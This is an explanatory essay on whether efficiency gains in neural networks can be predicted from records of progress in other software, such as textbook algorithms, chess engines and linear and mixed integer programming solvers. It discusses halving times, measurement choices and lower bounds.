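# Can neural network efficiency gains be predicted from progress in other kinds of software?

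## What the claim says and how efficiency progress is measured

A computing task gets cheaper when hardware improves, so each operation costs less, or when methods improve, so the task takes fewer operations. *Efficiency progress* is the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed result, excluding hardware gains. Researchers have decades of records of it for chess engines, for the solvers that plan production and staff rosters, and for textbook algorithms such as sorting. The record is much shorter for neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots. A neural network learns a skill through training, which adjusts a large set of internal numbers to fit examples. Running the trained network is called inference.

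Forecasters want to know how quickly neural networks will become more efficient, because that affects how soon a company can afford a given capability and how soon its rivals can copy it. Direct estimates vary widely. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter piece for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho (2026) collected estimates of yearly efficiency gains for language models, which ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including error bars. Some forecasters have therefore turned to the longer records of progress in other software. The objection is that machine learning research works too differently for those records to be useful.

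### The strong claim and three weaker ones

The strong form of the objection is that studying progress in other software, such as chess engines and solvers, does not help at all in predicting neural network efficiency gains. A single regularity shared by neural networks and other software would refute this. The weaker forms are more limited, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

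A sceptic might deny only that *speed* carries over. Solvers may halve the computation they need every year or so while image classifiers improve at a different pace. The sceptic might instead deny that *dependence on computing power* carries over. Perhaps researchers in one field make discoveries with pencil and paper, while those in another need ever larger machines, either to find improvements or to benefit much from them. Finally, the sceptic might deny that *the way gains get harder to find* carries over. Each doubling of efficiency tends to take more research than the last, and how much more could vary from field to field.

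How fast a field progresses depends on how much research it receives as well as how difficult progress is. A field with ten times as many researchers can move faster even if the same amount of work produces the same gain as elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, the first survey to compare the older records for this purpose, Katja Grace (2013) noted that research effort varies widely between problems, and therefore wanted to know how effort relates to improvement.

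Opinions differ on whether progress in AI gets harder in the same way as progress in other software. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, calls it "very plausible" that the design of intelligent machines will show the diminishing returns seen in chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also draws an inference from chess engines to AI research, but only on the condition that the two kinds of research are alike. The computer scientist Ernest Davis leaned the other way in an email that Grace reprints. He wrote that in language and vision software, a trivial method does fairly well, some easy improvements follow, and then progress becomes very hard. He could think of no very convincing cases of this pattern in computer science outside AI. This was an impression, and it concerned the quality of the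 output, not the computation used. The plateaus also did not last. For example, systems reached human level on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, within nine months.

### Reasons to expect a difference, and one not to

Computer scientists can often work out on paper how many steps a classical algorithm will take. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes on average a number of steps proportional to n log n for a list of n items, while many simpler methods take a number proportional to n². For a million items, that is roughly twenty million steps versus a trillion. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, explain that such analysis is impractical for deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) because the networks give approximate answers and there is no clear measure of a problem's difficulty. So researchers find out whether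 a change helps by trying it. For Grace's survey, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, described how a team led by Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition. He said the team took a well-established method, wrote a very fast version for graphics processors, and spent eight months trying out tricks.

But reliance on trial and error distinguishes neural networks from textbook algorithms, such as sorting, much more than it distinguishes them from chess engines. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, also work by trial and error, and they test so regularly that Epoch AI could use the number of tests as its measure of research effort.

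A sorting routine also has a fixed task, which is to put whatever list it gets in order, whereas a neural network is scored on a set of data, and a developer can raise the score by changing the training data. Ho thinks much of the efficiency progress in language models may have come from better training data, and less from algorithms than the usual name "algorithmic progress" implies. If Ho is right, much of what forecasters want to predict has no counterpart in the older fields, which seems a stronger reason for doubt than the role of experiment.

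A programmer can time a new sorting routine on a laptop, but the value of a change to a language model may become clear only in a very large training run. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas help more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A change that saves a larger factor on larger runs is called a *scale-dependent improvement*, and a laboratory with small machines would underrate it. Progress in machine learning might therefore depend more on experiment compute, the computing power spent on testing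 ideas, than progress in fields where tests need little computation.

These fields do resemble one another, though, because people in all of them look for ways to get the same result with less computation. Hernandez and Brown described this as optimisation, the search for the best option among very many. A chess engine searches for the best move, a scheduling solver for the best roster, and training for the internal numbers that give the fewest errors. They found their own result for image classifiers less surprising in light of the older records, and raised the possibility, without asserting it, of one long-running trend across optimisation problems. They limited their expectation of similar rates to similar tasks, within areas of AI that had received comparable investment and were widely agreed to have made large progress. The resemblance also extends to much of computing, including slow-moving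 fields, so by itself it is little help in predicting the rate of progress.

### Halving time

To measure efficiency progress, a researcher fixes a result, removes the contribution of hardware, and tracks how the computation needed to reach that result falls over the years. Fields differ in how they remove hardware. Neural network researchers usually count operations, since the count is the same on any machine. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the total for training a model is its *training compute*. Solver researchers can run old and new versions on one machine and compare the times. For games, Grace often could do neither, and instead estimated how much playing strength would have risen from faster hardware alone, then credited the rest to software. Any error in that hardware estimate also makes the software figure wrong.

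The usual summary is the *halving time*, the time in which the computation needed for a fixed result falls by half. If the requirement falls by a factor S over a period T, the number of halvings is the power to which 2 must rise to give S, so

halving time = T ÷ log₂(S)

Hernandez and Brown measured how much training compute networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. AlexNet scored 79.1%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less training compute to reach that accuracy. That is about 5.46 halvings in 84 months, or one every 15.4 months, though they report 16. At this rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. A threefold yearly reduction would mean a halving time of about seven and a half months.

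Doubling times make it easy, perhaps too easy, to compare progress in different fields. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, compared efficiency trends with doubling times of ten months for DNA sequencing, two years for transistor density and six years for solar energy. None of these rates is a sound basis for forecasting another without some account of a shared cause.

The halving time also depends on the level of performance chosen. Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reproduces a chart for image classifiers in which the halving time varies by about a factor of ten with the accuracy chosen. Hernandez and Brown had worried about this and checked a higher level of accuracy, which gave 17 months, close to their first figure. That agreement is some reassurance, but the halving time could still differ at other levels.

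Measured progress can also depend on the direction of the comparison. Analysts can measure how much less computation a new method needs to match an old result, or how much more the old method would need to match a new one. The two answers agree when an improvement saves the same factor at every scale. They differ for an improvement like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, because the new result lies further up the scale, where the gap is wider. Gundlach and colleagues add that the apparent rate of progress then depends on the baseline method, and that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. Halving times for chess and language models may therefore differ only because the analysts made different choices.

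### Training, inference and data efficiency

"Efficiency" covers at least three quantities. *Training efficiency* is about how much computation it takes to train a model to a given quality, and *inference efficiency* is about how much it takes to run the model once. *Data efficiency* is about how many examples a model must process to reach a given quality.

They can move in opposite directions. Hernandez and Brown split their training savings into fewer passes over the images, which they call data efficiency, and less computation per pass:

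| Network | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total training saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet (first version) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet spent more than twice as much computation on each pass as AlexNet and still came out ahead, because it needed eleven times fewer passes. ShuffleNet then had much lower data efficiency than GoogLeNet and about five times its training efficiency. An analyst who followed only the passes would have recorded a step backwards. (Fewer passes means that the network looks at the same pictures fewer times. It does not mean that the researchers could have collected fewer pictures.)

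The compute needed for inference at AlexNet's level of performance fell 18-fold in five years. This is a separate trend from training efficiency, though the pace was similar in this case. Hernandez and Brown had far fewer data points for inference and say only that the two rates might be similar.

A solver has no training stage, so its record measures only how efficiently it runs, and the natural counterpart in a neural network is inference. The best-known figures for neural networks, however, are for training. Epoch AI faced this mismatch when it compared several fields. Its figures for computer vision measured training efficiency, those for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) measured the number of samples needed, and it warned that neither exactly matched the quantity its model required. The model was of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration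 of AI progress from better software alone. Running efficiency matters in that model because it allows more AI researchers to work on the same machines.

### Grace's survey of six fields

The same prospect prompted the comparison. Grace wrote the 2013 survey as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and began with the idea that once the most capable minds are software, they may improve as fast as their algorithms do. Grace therefore looked at how fast existing algorithms improve, whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps, and whether it slows down. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably became twice as good in between six months and five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. MIRI's announcement of the report gives the same purpose.

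The six fields were logic solvers, game playing (chess and Go), the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (scheduling and similar planning problems) and machine learning. Grace drew on contest results, rating lists and published retrospectives, and called the result "a collection of first glances". Where the data allowed, Grace subtracted hardware's approximate share from total progress. Research effort was much harder to measure than results, so the survey contains little about how much effort each gain took.

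Its main finding is that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. If hardware speed doubled ten times over some period, better algorithms would have added the equivalent of five to ten more doublings. Improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth over several years.

Grace's survey compares several older fields with hardware, but it can't show whether neural networks resemble them. For machine learning, Grace had only accuracy scores, not figures for the computation needed to reach a fixed result. Those scores showed steeply diminishing progress, but accuracy can be a misleading measure. A gain of five percentage points cuts errors by a little under half when accuracy rises from 89% to 94%, but about five-hundredfold when it rises from 94.99% to 99.99%. Grace recognized this problem and pointed out that progress that slows by one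 measure always speeds up by some other. Seven years later, Hernandez and Brown published measurements that made image classifiers comparable with the solvers.

Grace also warned that people write about algorithms that have improved a lot, sometimes to win support for more research, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others. Grace therefore advised treating many of the survey's estimates as optimistic and trusting contests over retrospectives. Consistent with this, solver contests in the survey showed gains of 5 to 15 percent a year, while retrospectives on problems picked afterwards showed much faster progress. The neural network record has the same selection bias, since Hernandez and Brown measured only tasks with heavy investment and acknowledged success. This weakens any argument from similar speeds, because fields will look alike if they enter the record for having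 moved fast.

### What would count as evidence

The table lists what to look for. The letter *r* stands for the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

| What might carry over | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Halving times for neural networks lie well outside those of the older fields | They lie inside, and the older fields agree closely enough to give a usable forecast |
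| Dependence on computing power | Only in neural networks do savings grow with scale, or progress slow when computing power stops growing | Solvers, chess engines and classical algorithms behave the same way |
| How gains get harder to find | *r* differs by more than the error in the estimates | *r* agrees, with errors small enough for the agreement to mean something |

The condition on usable forecasts is needed because the older fields might differ enormously from one another. Almost any rate of progress in neural networks would then fall within their range, and a forecaster would learn very little from that. A fair test of speed also has to compare the same kind of efficiency, and preferably fields with similar research effort.

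A prediction by Robin Hanson (2013) offers a sharper test for computing power. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Hanson discussed a draft of Grace's findings and wondered whether better hardware leads to better algorithms by letting researchers explore more ideas. If so, Hanson argued, algorithms that run one step at a time should improve more slowly from then on, because progress in the hardware they use had slowed, while algorithms that spread work over many processors should keep improving at the same rate. Finding this pattern across many kinds of software would count against the claim, while finding it only in neural networks would count for it.

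Most of the available evidence is historical, and computing power, research effort and efficiency all rose together in that record. Experiments could separate them. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes the general case for running them, and Ho suggests two that are directly relevant to the question. One would repeat comparisons of old and new methods at much larger scales, and the other would observe how progress changes when researchers run short of computing power.

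## Textbook algorithms: 113 problems compared

Grace warned that people tend to write about the algorithms that have improved most. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), the MIT researchers Sherry and Thompson reduced this bias by taking their problems from textbooks. They chose 11 subfields, including cryptography, databases and bioinformatics, based on the courses of 20 leading computer science programmes. For each subfield they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, for a total of 57, as some subfields had no early textbooks. They included a problem if a textbook author thought it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper addressed it directly. The second condition excluded teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi. The problems were not chosen for their speed of progress, though textbook authors may still prefer ones with a good history of improvement.

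Sherry and Thompson used the textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to assemble 113 *algorithm families*, each a group of methods that solve the same problem. Merge sort and bubble sort, for example, belong to one family because both put a list in order by comparing its items. They left out methods that give approximate answers, save only memory, or spread the same work over more processors. They recorded an improvement only when a new algorithm lowered the family's asymptotic running time. The average family has eight algorithms and improved 1.44 times after its first algorithm.

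### From running times to yearly rates

The number of steps an algorithm takes depends on the size of its input, usually called n. Suppose a sorting routine takes 0.5(n² + n) steps. When n is large, the n² term is much larger than the n term, so computer scientists drop the n term and the constant 0.5 and write O(n²). This is the *asymptotic running time*. It describes how the work grows with n but doesn't give the time in seconds. Doubling the input roughly quadruples the work of an O(n²) method and doubles that of an O(n) method. Sherry and Thompson used the worst case, meaning the input of a given size that takes longest, because this requires no assumption about which inputs are typical.

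To get a rate, they put a specific n into the old and new formulas and divided:

improvement = old steps at n ÷ new steps at n

yearly rate = improvement^(1/t) − 1, where t is the number of years

One of their examples is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a brute-force method that takes n³ steps for a list of n numbers. He then found a method that takes n² steps, Shamos found one that takes n log n, and in 1982 Kadane found one that takes n. For a million numbers, going from n³ to n cuts the number of steps by a factor of a trillion. This is an average improvement of about 93 percent a year over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, although all of the improvement came in the first five years.

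The gain depends heavily on the choice of n. The next table shows the gain from a single discovery, replacing an n² method with an n log n method, averaged over 40 years.

| Items | Steps at n² | Steps at n log n | Saving | Yearly rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times | 12% | 6.0 years |
| A million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times | 31% | 2.6 years |
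| A billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million times | 54% | 1.6 years |

A rate of progress for an algorithm therefore means little without a stated problem size. Savings that grow with scale, like the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, are also normal in classical algorithms, where their size can be calculated in advance from the formulas. A sceptic can't cite such savings as evidence that machine learning differs in kind from other software.

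### A very wide range of rates

Sherry and Thompson calculated rates for 110 of the families, leaving out three whose early and late formulas were too different to compare. They compared these rates with the growth of processor speed between 1978 and 2017 on SPECInt, a standard benchmark. Their earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, gives the hardware gain since 1978 as 50,000-fold, or roughly 32 percent a year.

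| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement | Halving time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 18% | 6% | 11.9 years |
| A million | 30% | 15% | 5.0 years |
| A billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

The median family improved faster than hardware only for problems of about a trillion items. But the median is a poor guide here, because the families fall into two large clusters with some in between. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent (over elevenfold) a year, a halving time of less than three and a half months.

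Most problems in the second cluster went from exponential to polynomial running time. With an exponential method, each added item multiplies the work. If it doubles the work, a hundred items need about 10³⁰ steps, which no computer can manage. With a polynomial method, the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the number of items, n, such as n³. Building the best possible binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, took exponential time by the naive method. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reached n log n.

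Some problems are in the cluster without progress because of how Sherry and Thompson measured gains. When one exponential-time algorithm replaced another, they scored the gain as zero because the problem was still too large to solve. This rule is sensible for measuring practical progress, but it leaves out some real theoretical advances.

The compute needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. That is faster than the median textbook family improved, even for problems with a billion items, but much slower than the fastest 14 percent. The neural network rate is therefore within the range for textbook algorithms, but that range is so wide that almost any rate would be. A forecaster who knew only that neural networks were another family of algorithms could not have said whether to expect no progress or a tenfold gain every year.

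The spread doesn't seem to depend on how Sherry and Thompson grouped the problems. Their earlier draft used 128 families and gave 17, 30 and 45 percent instead of 18, 30 and 43, with the same medians. They also checked whether dropping the constants had made the newer algorithms look better than they were, which could happen if a method with a better formula did more work at every step. For 65 percent of the families, they reconstructed the number of steps in the first and last algorithms, often by counting loops in the original papers. The improvements were nearly the same with constants as without. The algorithms they couldn't reconstruct may have larger constants, since complicated methods are harder to count and more likely to have large constants.

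Progress in these families came in rare jumps. Between 1940 and 2019, a problem solved in n² steps had on average a 0.5 percent chance per year of getting an algorithm that takes n steps. Grace found mostly smooth and incremental improvement. The two findings are compatible because Sherry and Thompson counted only changes to asymptotic running time, which small improvements usually don't affect. Neural network research produces many small improvements, so its progress is probably closer to what Grace measured.

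The jumps also became less common. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest this may be because some algorithms were already optimal, the easy discoveries had been made, or researchers had moved to approximate methods. The slowdown alone isn't enough to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, because that also requires measuring the effort.

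### Where progress has to stop

A *lower bound* is a proof that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain amount of work. The simplest lower bounds come from the need to read the input. A program that colours a map must look at each region at least once, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of regions. Daily Baltic's *Researchers find fastest way to color any planar map* (2026) describes a new four-colour method that achieves this linear growth rate, so no later method can improve on that rate.

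Sorting has a stronger bound. A list of n items can start in n! different orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and each comparison of two items has only two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. For a million items, any comparison-based method therefore needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort needs about 19 million, so future research can reduce the number of comparisons by only 2 or 3 percent.

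Liu and later co-workers surveyed such bounds to see how close known algorithms are to optimal, starting with Liu's master's thesis, *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (2021). *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the problems studied had reached the best possible asymptotic running time. This half is different from the half that showed no improvement. For example, the maximum subarray problem improved a trillionfold before reaching its limit in 1982, which exists because any method has to read all the numbers. Extrapolating its progress from 1977 to 1982 would have wrongly predicted further improvement.

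Other apparent limits were only conjectures. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the known algorithm took about n² steps for a list of n numbers. As Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) recalls, researchers widely believed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2, largely because many people had tried and failed. Another problem, 3-SAT, is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. Both conjectures were disproved within a few weeks of each other in October 2026. The blog's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT, whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. Some of the long plateau in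 these families therefore came from the difficulty of finding better algorithms, although it had looked as if there were none left to find.

Nobody has proved a comparable limit for training neural networks, and it is hard even to state one, because a lower bound needs an exact description of the problem. A program with the answers stored in a table could meet an exact target such as "label 79.1 percent of these photographs correctly" without any training. The goal is a network that learns from examples and then labels new photographs correctly, and the least computation needed for that depends on regularities in the visual world that no one has described mathematically. Lower bounds that rest on no conjecture are also "far beyond current techniques" for general models of computation, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026).

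Parts of the process do have limits. Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers. For two grids with N rows and N columns, the school method takes about N³ steps, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI has proved the best possible exponent to be exactly 9/4, with an algorithm in October 2026 and a matching lower bound in November. The lower bound limits only this operation, and a developer can still design a network that needs fewer or smaller multiplications. It also doesn't restrict the sources of the savings since AlexNet, which were fewer passes over the images and less computation per pass.

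Li and colleagues point to a different limit, which applies to running a network. A network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations per answer, so it can only approximate answers to problems that provably need more. This restricts what a network can do but doesn't limit how efficiently someone can train it. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether neural networks are near the beginning or the end of their efficiency gains. Many textbook problems have reached a limit, but that record doesn't help locate one for neural networks.

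### Approximate answers

Exact algorithms may be the wrong comparison if networks have to approximate. *Approximation algorithms* accept a limited error in return for speed. Li and colleagues measured the gains from using them on 118 textbook problems, largely the same ones Sherry and Thompson studied.

Accepting an approximate answer can save a great deal of computation. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Solving one case with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time. An approximation algorithm whose work grows with the cube of the number of stops can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes, and its route is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Between a quarter and a third of the problems for which no known exact method is fast enough to be practical have a polynomial-time approximation algorithm.

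But Li and colleagues found that approximation brought a significant asymptotic gain for only about 20 percent of the problems. When they calculated speedups for inputs of a thousand, a million and a billion items, 85 to 90 percent of the problems had no noticeable speedup at any level of allowed error. Sixty of the 118 had no approximation algorithm, in some cases because the answer can only be yes or no. A few problems gained more than 1,000 percent a year, and very few had moderate gains.

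The gains from switching to approximation algorithms come from accepting a worse answer, whereas efficiency progress holds the result fixed. Approximation algorithms do look closer to neural networks than sorting routines do, since both give inexact answers. But neural networks were inexact from the start, so the right counterpart would be progress from one approximation algorithm to a more efficient one with the same error. Li and colleagues' yearly rates don't isolate this progress, because they take the difference between the best exact method and the best approximate one and spread it over the years since the first algorithm for the problem. Their history of the travelling salesman problem includes some progress of this kind, as several smaller improvements after the large first one.

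An approximation algorithm has a proven limit on its error for every possible input, whereas a neural network has a score on a sample of typical inputs. Li and colleagues argue that if few textbook problems allow approximation with guarantees, many functions learned by AI will probably lack guarantees too, and they are sceptical that deep learning will find good approximations everywhere. Their argument is reasonable for reliability but weaker for efficiency, because a network can be accurate on ordinary inputs with little computation even where no method does well on the worst ones. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 probably matters little here because it also concerns worst cases. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that it implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximation an existing technique gives is as hard as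 some of the hardest problems in computing.

Approximation algorithms thus resemble neural networks more closely, but their rates of improvement are a poor guide to neural network progress. Most gains in approximation algorithms are either negligible or enormous, while image classifiers improved by around 70 percent a year through a series of moderate steps.

### A famous result with little to save

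A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem that had been open for decades by finding such a tree in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. In the same month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) brought another textbook problem close to linear time. Nothing in the decades of slow progress on these problems suggested that two such results would arrive together, and they came when AI began to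 do the research.

The spanning tree result is a large theoretical advance, but it could save little running time in practice. The best earlier method without random choices took n α(n) steps, where α is the inverse Ackermann function, which grows extremely slowly. Before the new result, Cristian noted in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that α is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist, and concluded that "in practice, the problem is solved." Removing α can therefore save at most a factor of four, and only if the new method does no more work per step than the old one.

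Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, cites the first explicit worst-case figure for a linear method, 944 comparisons per link. A much older method sorts the links by weight, then adds them in order, skipping any that join points already connected. Sorting a million links takes about 19 comparisons per link, plus one more each time the number of links doubles. A guarantee of 944 would beat that only for networks with more than about 10²⁸⁴ links, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, outperforms brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

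Zadeh then cut the guaranteed maximum from 944 comparisons per link to less than 5.824, and proved that no method can guarantee fewer than 1.641 on every large network. These figures count only comparisons, so a program that uses the method could still be slow because of its other work. The maximum fell about 160-fold before the end of November, but this is no progress on Sherry and Thompson's measure, because the asymptotic running time was linear before and after.

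## Solvers for optimisation and logic problems

A solver is a program that accepts any problem of a general form and searches for an answer. People who write solvers care more about practical running time than about theoretical advances like the minimum spanning tree result.

Three kinds of solver have long records. In *linear programming* (LP), the solver chooses quantities, such as how many litres of each crude oil a refinery should buy, to minimise a cost within limits that are all simple sums. *Mixed integer programming* (MIP) also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline puts on each route. In *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT), the solver looks for true-or-false values that meet every condition on a list, for example to check whether any combination of inputs makes a chip design fail.

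To measure progress, researchers run an old and a new solver on the same problems and the same computer, then divide the old solver's running time by the new one's. Old solvers often fail to finish, so researchers must either leave those problems out or substitute another number for the missing running time. Much of the disagreement about how fast solvers improve comes from this choice.

### The 43-million-fold speedup

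The most quoted figure comes from Martin Grötschel, a mathematician at the Zuse Institute in Berlin, whose account Grace included in the 2013 survey. Grötschel described a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and linear programming methods of the time. In 2003 it took about one minute, a 43-million-fold improvement. He credited a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

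The factor of 43,000 appears to come from a test by Robert Bixby, a developer of the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi. His slides *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describe a planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on this model, on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days to finish. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. The 2003 version was therefore about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

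The figure of 82 years probably comes from this result, since 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is 81.6 years. So the software factor is based on a measurement, but the total also depends on a round number for hardware.

All three versions used the same basic method, the primal simplex algorithm that George Dantzig introduced in 1947. The gain came from carrying out its steps more efficiently, for instance by using the fact that most entries in a large model are zero. Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in asymptotic running time, so they would have recorded no progress.

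One planning problem is a poor guide to progress in linear programming as a whole. The computation needed to solve it halved about every 12 months. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports an average improvement of 3,300-fold across a set of test models from 1988 to 2004, a halving time of about 16 months. The planning problem's improvement was therefore about 13 times the average, even though the average used the fastest of three methods for each model.

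Size probably accounts for a good part of the difference. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Bixby covering 1997 to 2001. The average speedup was 2.3 over 677 models, but over 20 for models with more than 500,000 constraints. These figures imply that solving time halved every 40 months across all the models and every 11 months for the large ones, with the same software over the same four years. The planning model was nearly as large as the models in the large group.

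The average rate didn't last either. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard linear programming algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004, so a forecast made in 2004 from the 16-month halving time would have been badly wrong. But earlier forecasts had been too pessimistic. In the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work on the simplex algorithm, the general feeling was that it had little room left to improve, and the 3,300-fold improvement came after that.

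### Two records for mixed integer programming

Mixed integer solvers mostly use *branch and bound*. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the problem as an ordinary linear programme. If the answer assigns 3.5 aircraft to a route, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most 3 and another with at least 4, and treats each in the same way. It discards any version that can't beat the best whole-number answer found so far. The number of versions can grow enormously, so developers look for ways to reduce it, such as adding *cutting planes*, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones.

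In late 2007, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 problems from companies and universities, with a limit of 30,000 seconds (just over eight hours) per run. He compared each version with the next on the problems that at least one of the two had solved, counting a failed run as 30,000 seconds. For each pair of versions, he averaged the speedups using the geometric mean, which is suited to ratios. He multiplied these averages to get a total improvement of more than 29,000-fold.

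A single CPLEX release in 1998 made the solver more than ten times faster. Mathematicians had been publishing ideas for mixed integer programming for some thirty years, but commercial developers had barely used them, and the CPLEX team put as many as it could into that release. The gains therefore appear in the record when they reached a product, which makes them harder to match with research effort when estimating *r*.

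Gurobi's first version, in 2009, was about as fast as the last CPLEX version in the test, and by 2012 later versions were another 16.2 times faster. Combined with the CPLEX speedup, this gives an improvement of about 470,000-fold over the 21 years from 1991, with solving time halving every 13 months. Hernandez and Brown plotted this series by release date and reported the same 13 months, which was later used in a 2020 forecast of AI progress. They labelled the series linear programming, but the problems were mixed integer ones, and linear programming itself had almost stopped improving by then.

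Other totals for the series fit this rate. Bixby later put the improvement from 1991 to 2015 at over 1.1 million-fold, while *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, gives 780,000-fold for the same years. Both imply a halving time of 14 to 15 months. Grace's summary gives a slightly faster rate, with some mixed integer solvers roughly doubling in speed each year.

Bixby's measurements are the best-known record of progress in older software. Hernandez and Brown noted that he headed Gurobi, a solver vendor, and had an incentive to show large gains, though the gains he found may still be real. They also said this was the fastest progress they knew of in any related field over the period, which makes it an extreme case.

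Koch and colleagues found much slower progress. They ran solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern computer and compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one for each problem. On problems that both could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for mixed integer programming. Over 20 years, that means solving time halved every 6.3 years for linear programming and every 3.5 years for mixed integer programming. In separate tests, hardware had become about 20 times faster, so it contributed more than algorithms did for linear programming.

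The table compares these mixed integer results with two older studies that Koch and colleagues cite.

| Study | Solvers compared | Average speedup | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby | CPLEX and then Gurobi, 1991 to 2012 | 470,000 | 13 months |
| Lodi | CPLEX, 1991 and 2007 | 68 | 32 months |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | CPLEX, 2002 and 2012 | 4.7 | 54 months |
| Koch and colleagues | Best available, about 2001 and 2020 | 50 | 43 months |

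### Why the records differ

Part of the explanation is that Bixby's series includes the tenfold jump of 1998 and a jump of about 5.5-fold in 1994, both of which came before the period that Koch and colleagues studied.

But timing can't explain the difference between Bixby's and Lodi's results. Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 with CPLEX 11.0, the first and last CPLEX versions in Bixby's test, and found a speedup of 68, where Bixby had found 29,000. The two seem to have drawn on much the same collection of problems, since Lodi's study and Bixby's slides both mention 1,852 problems.

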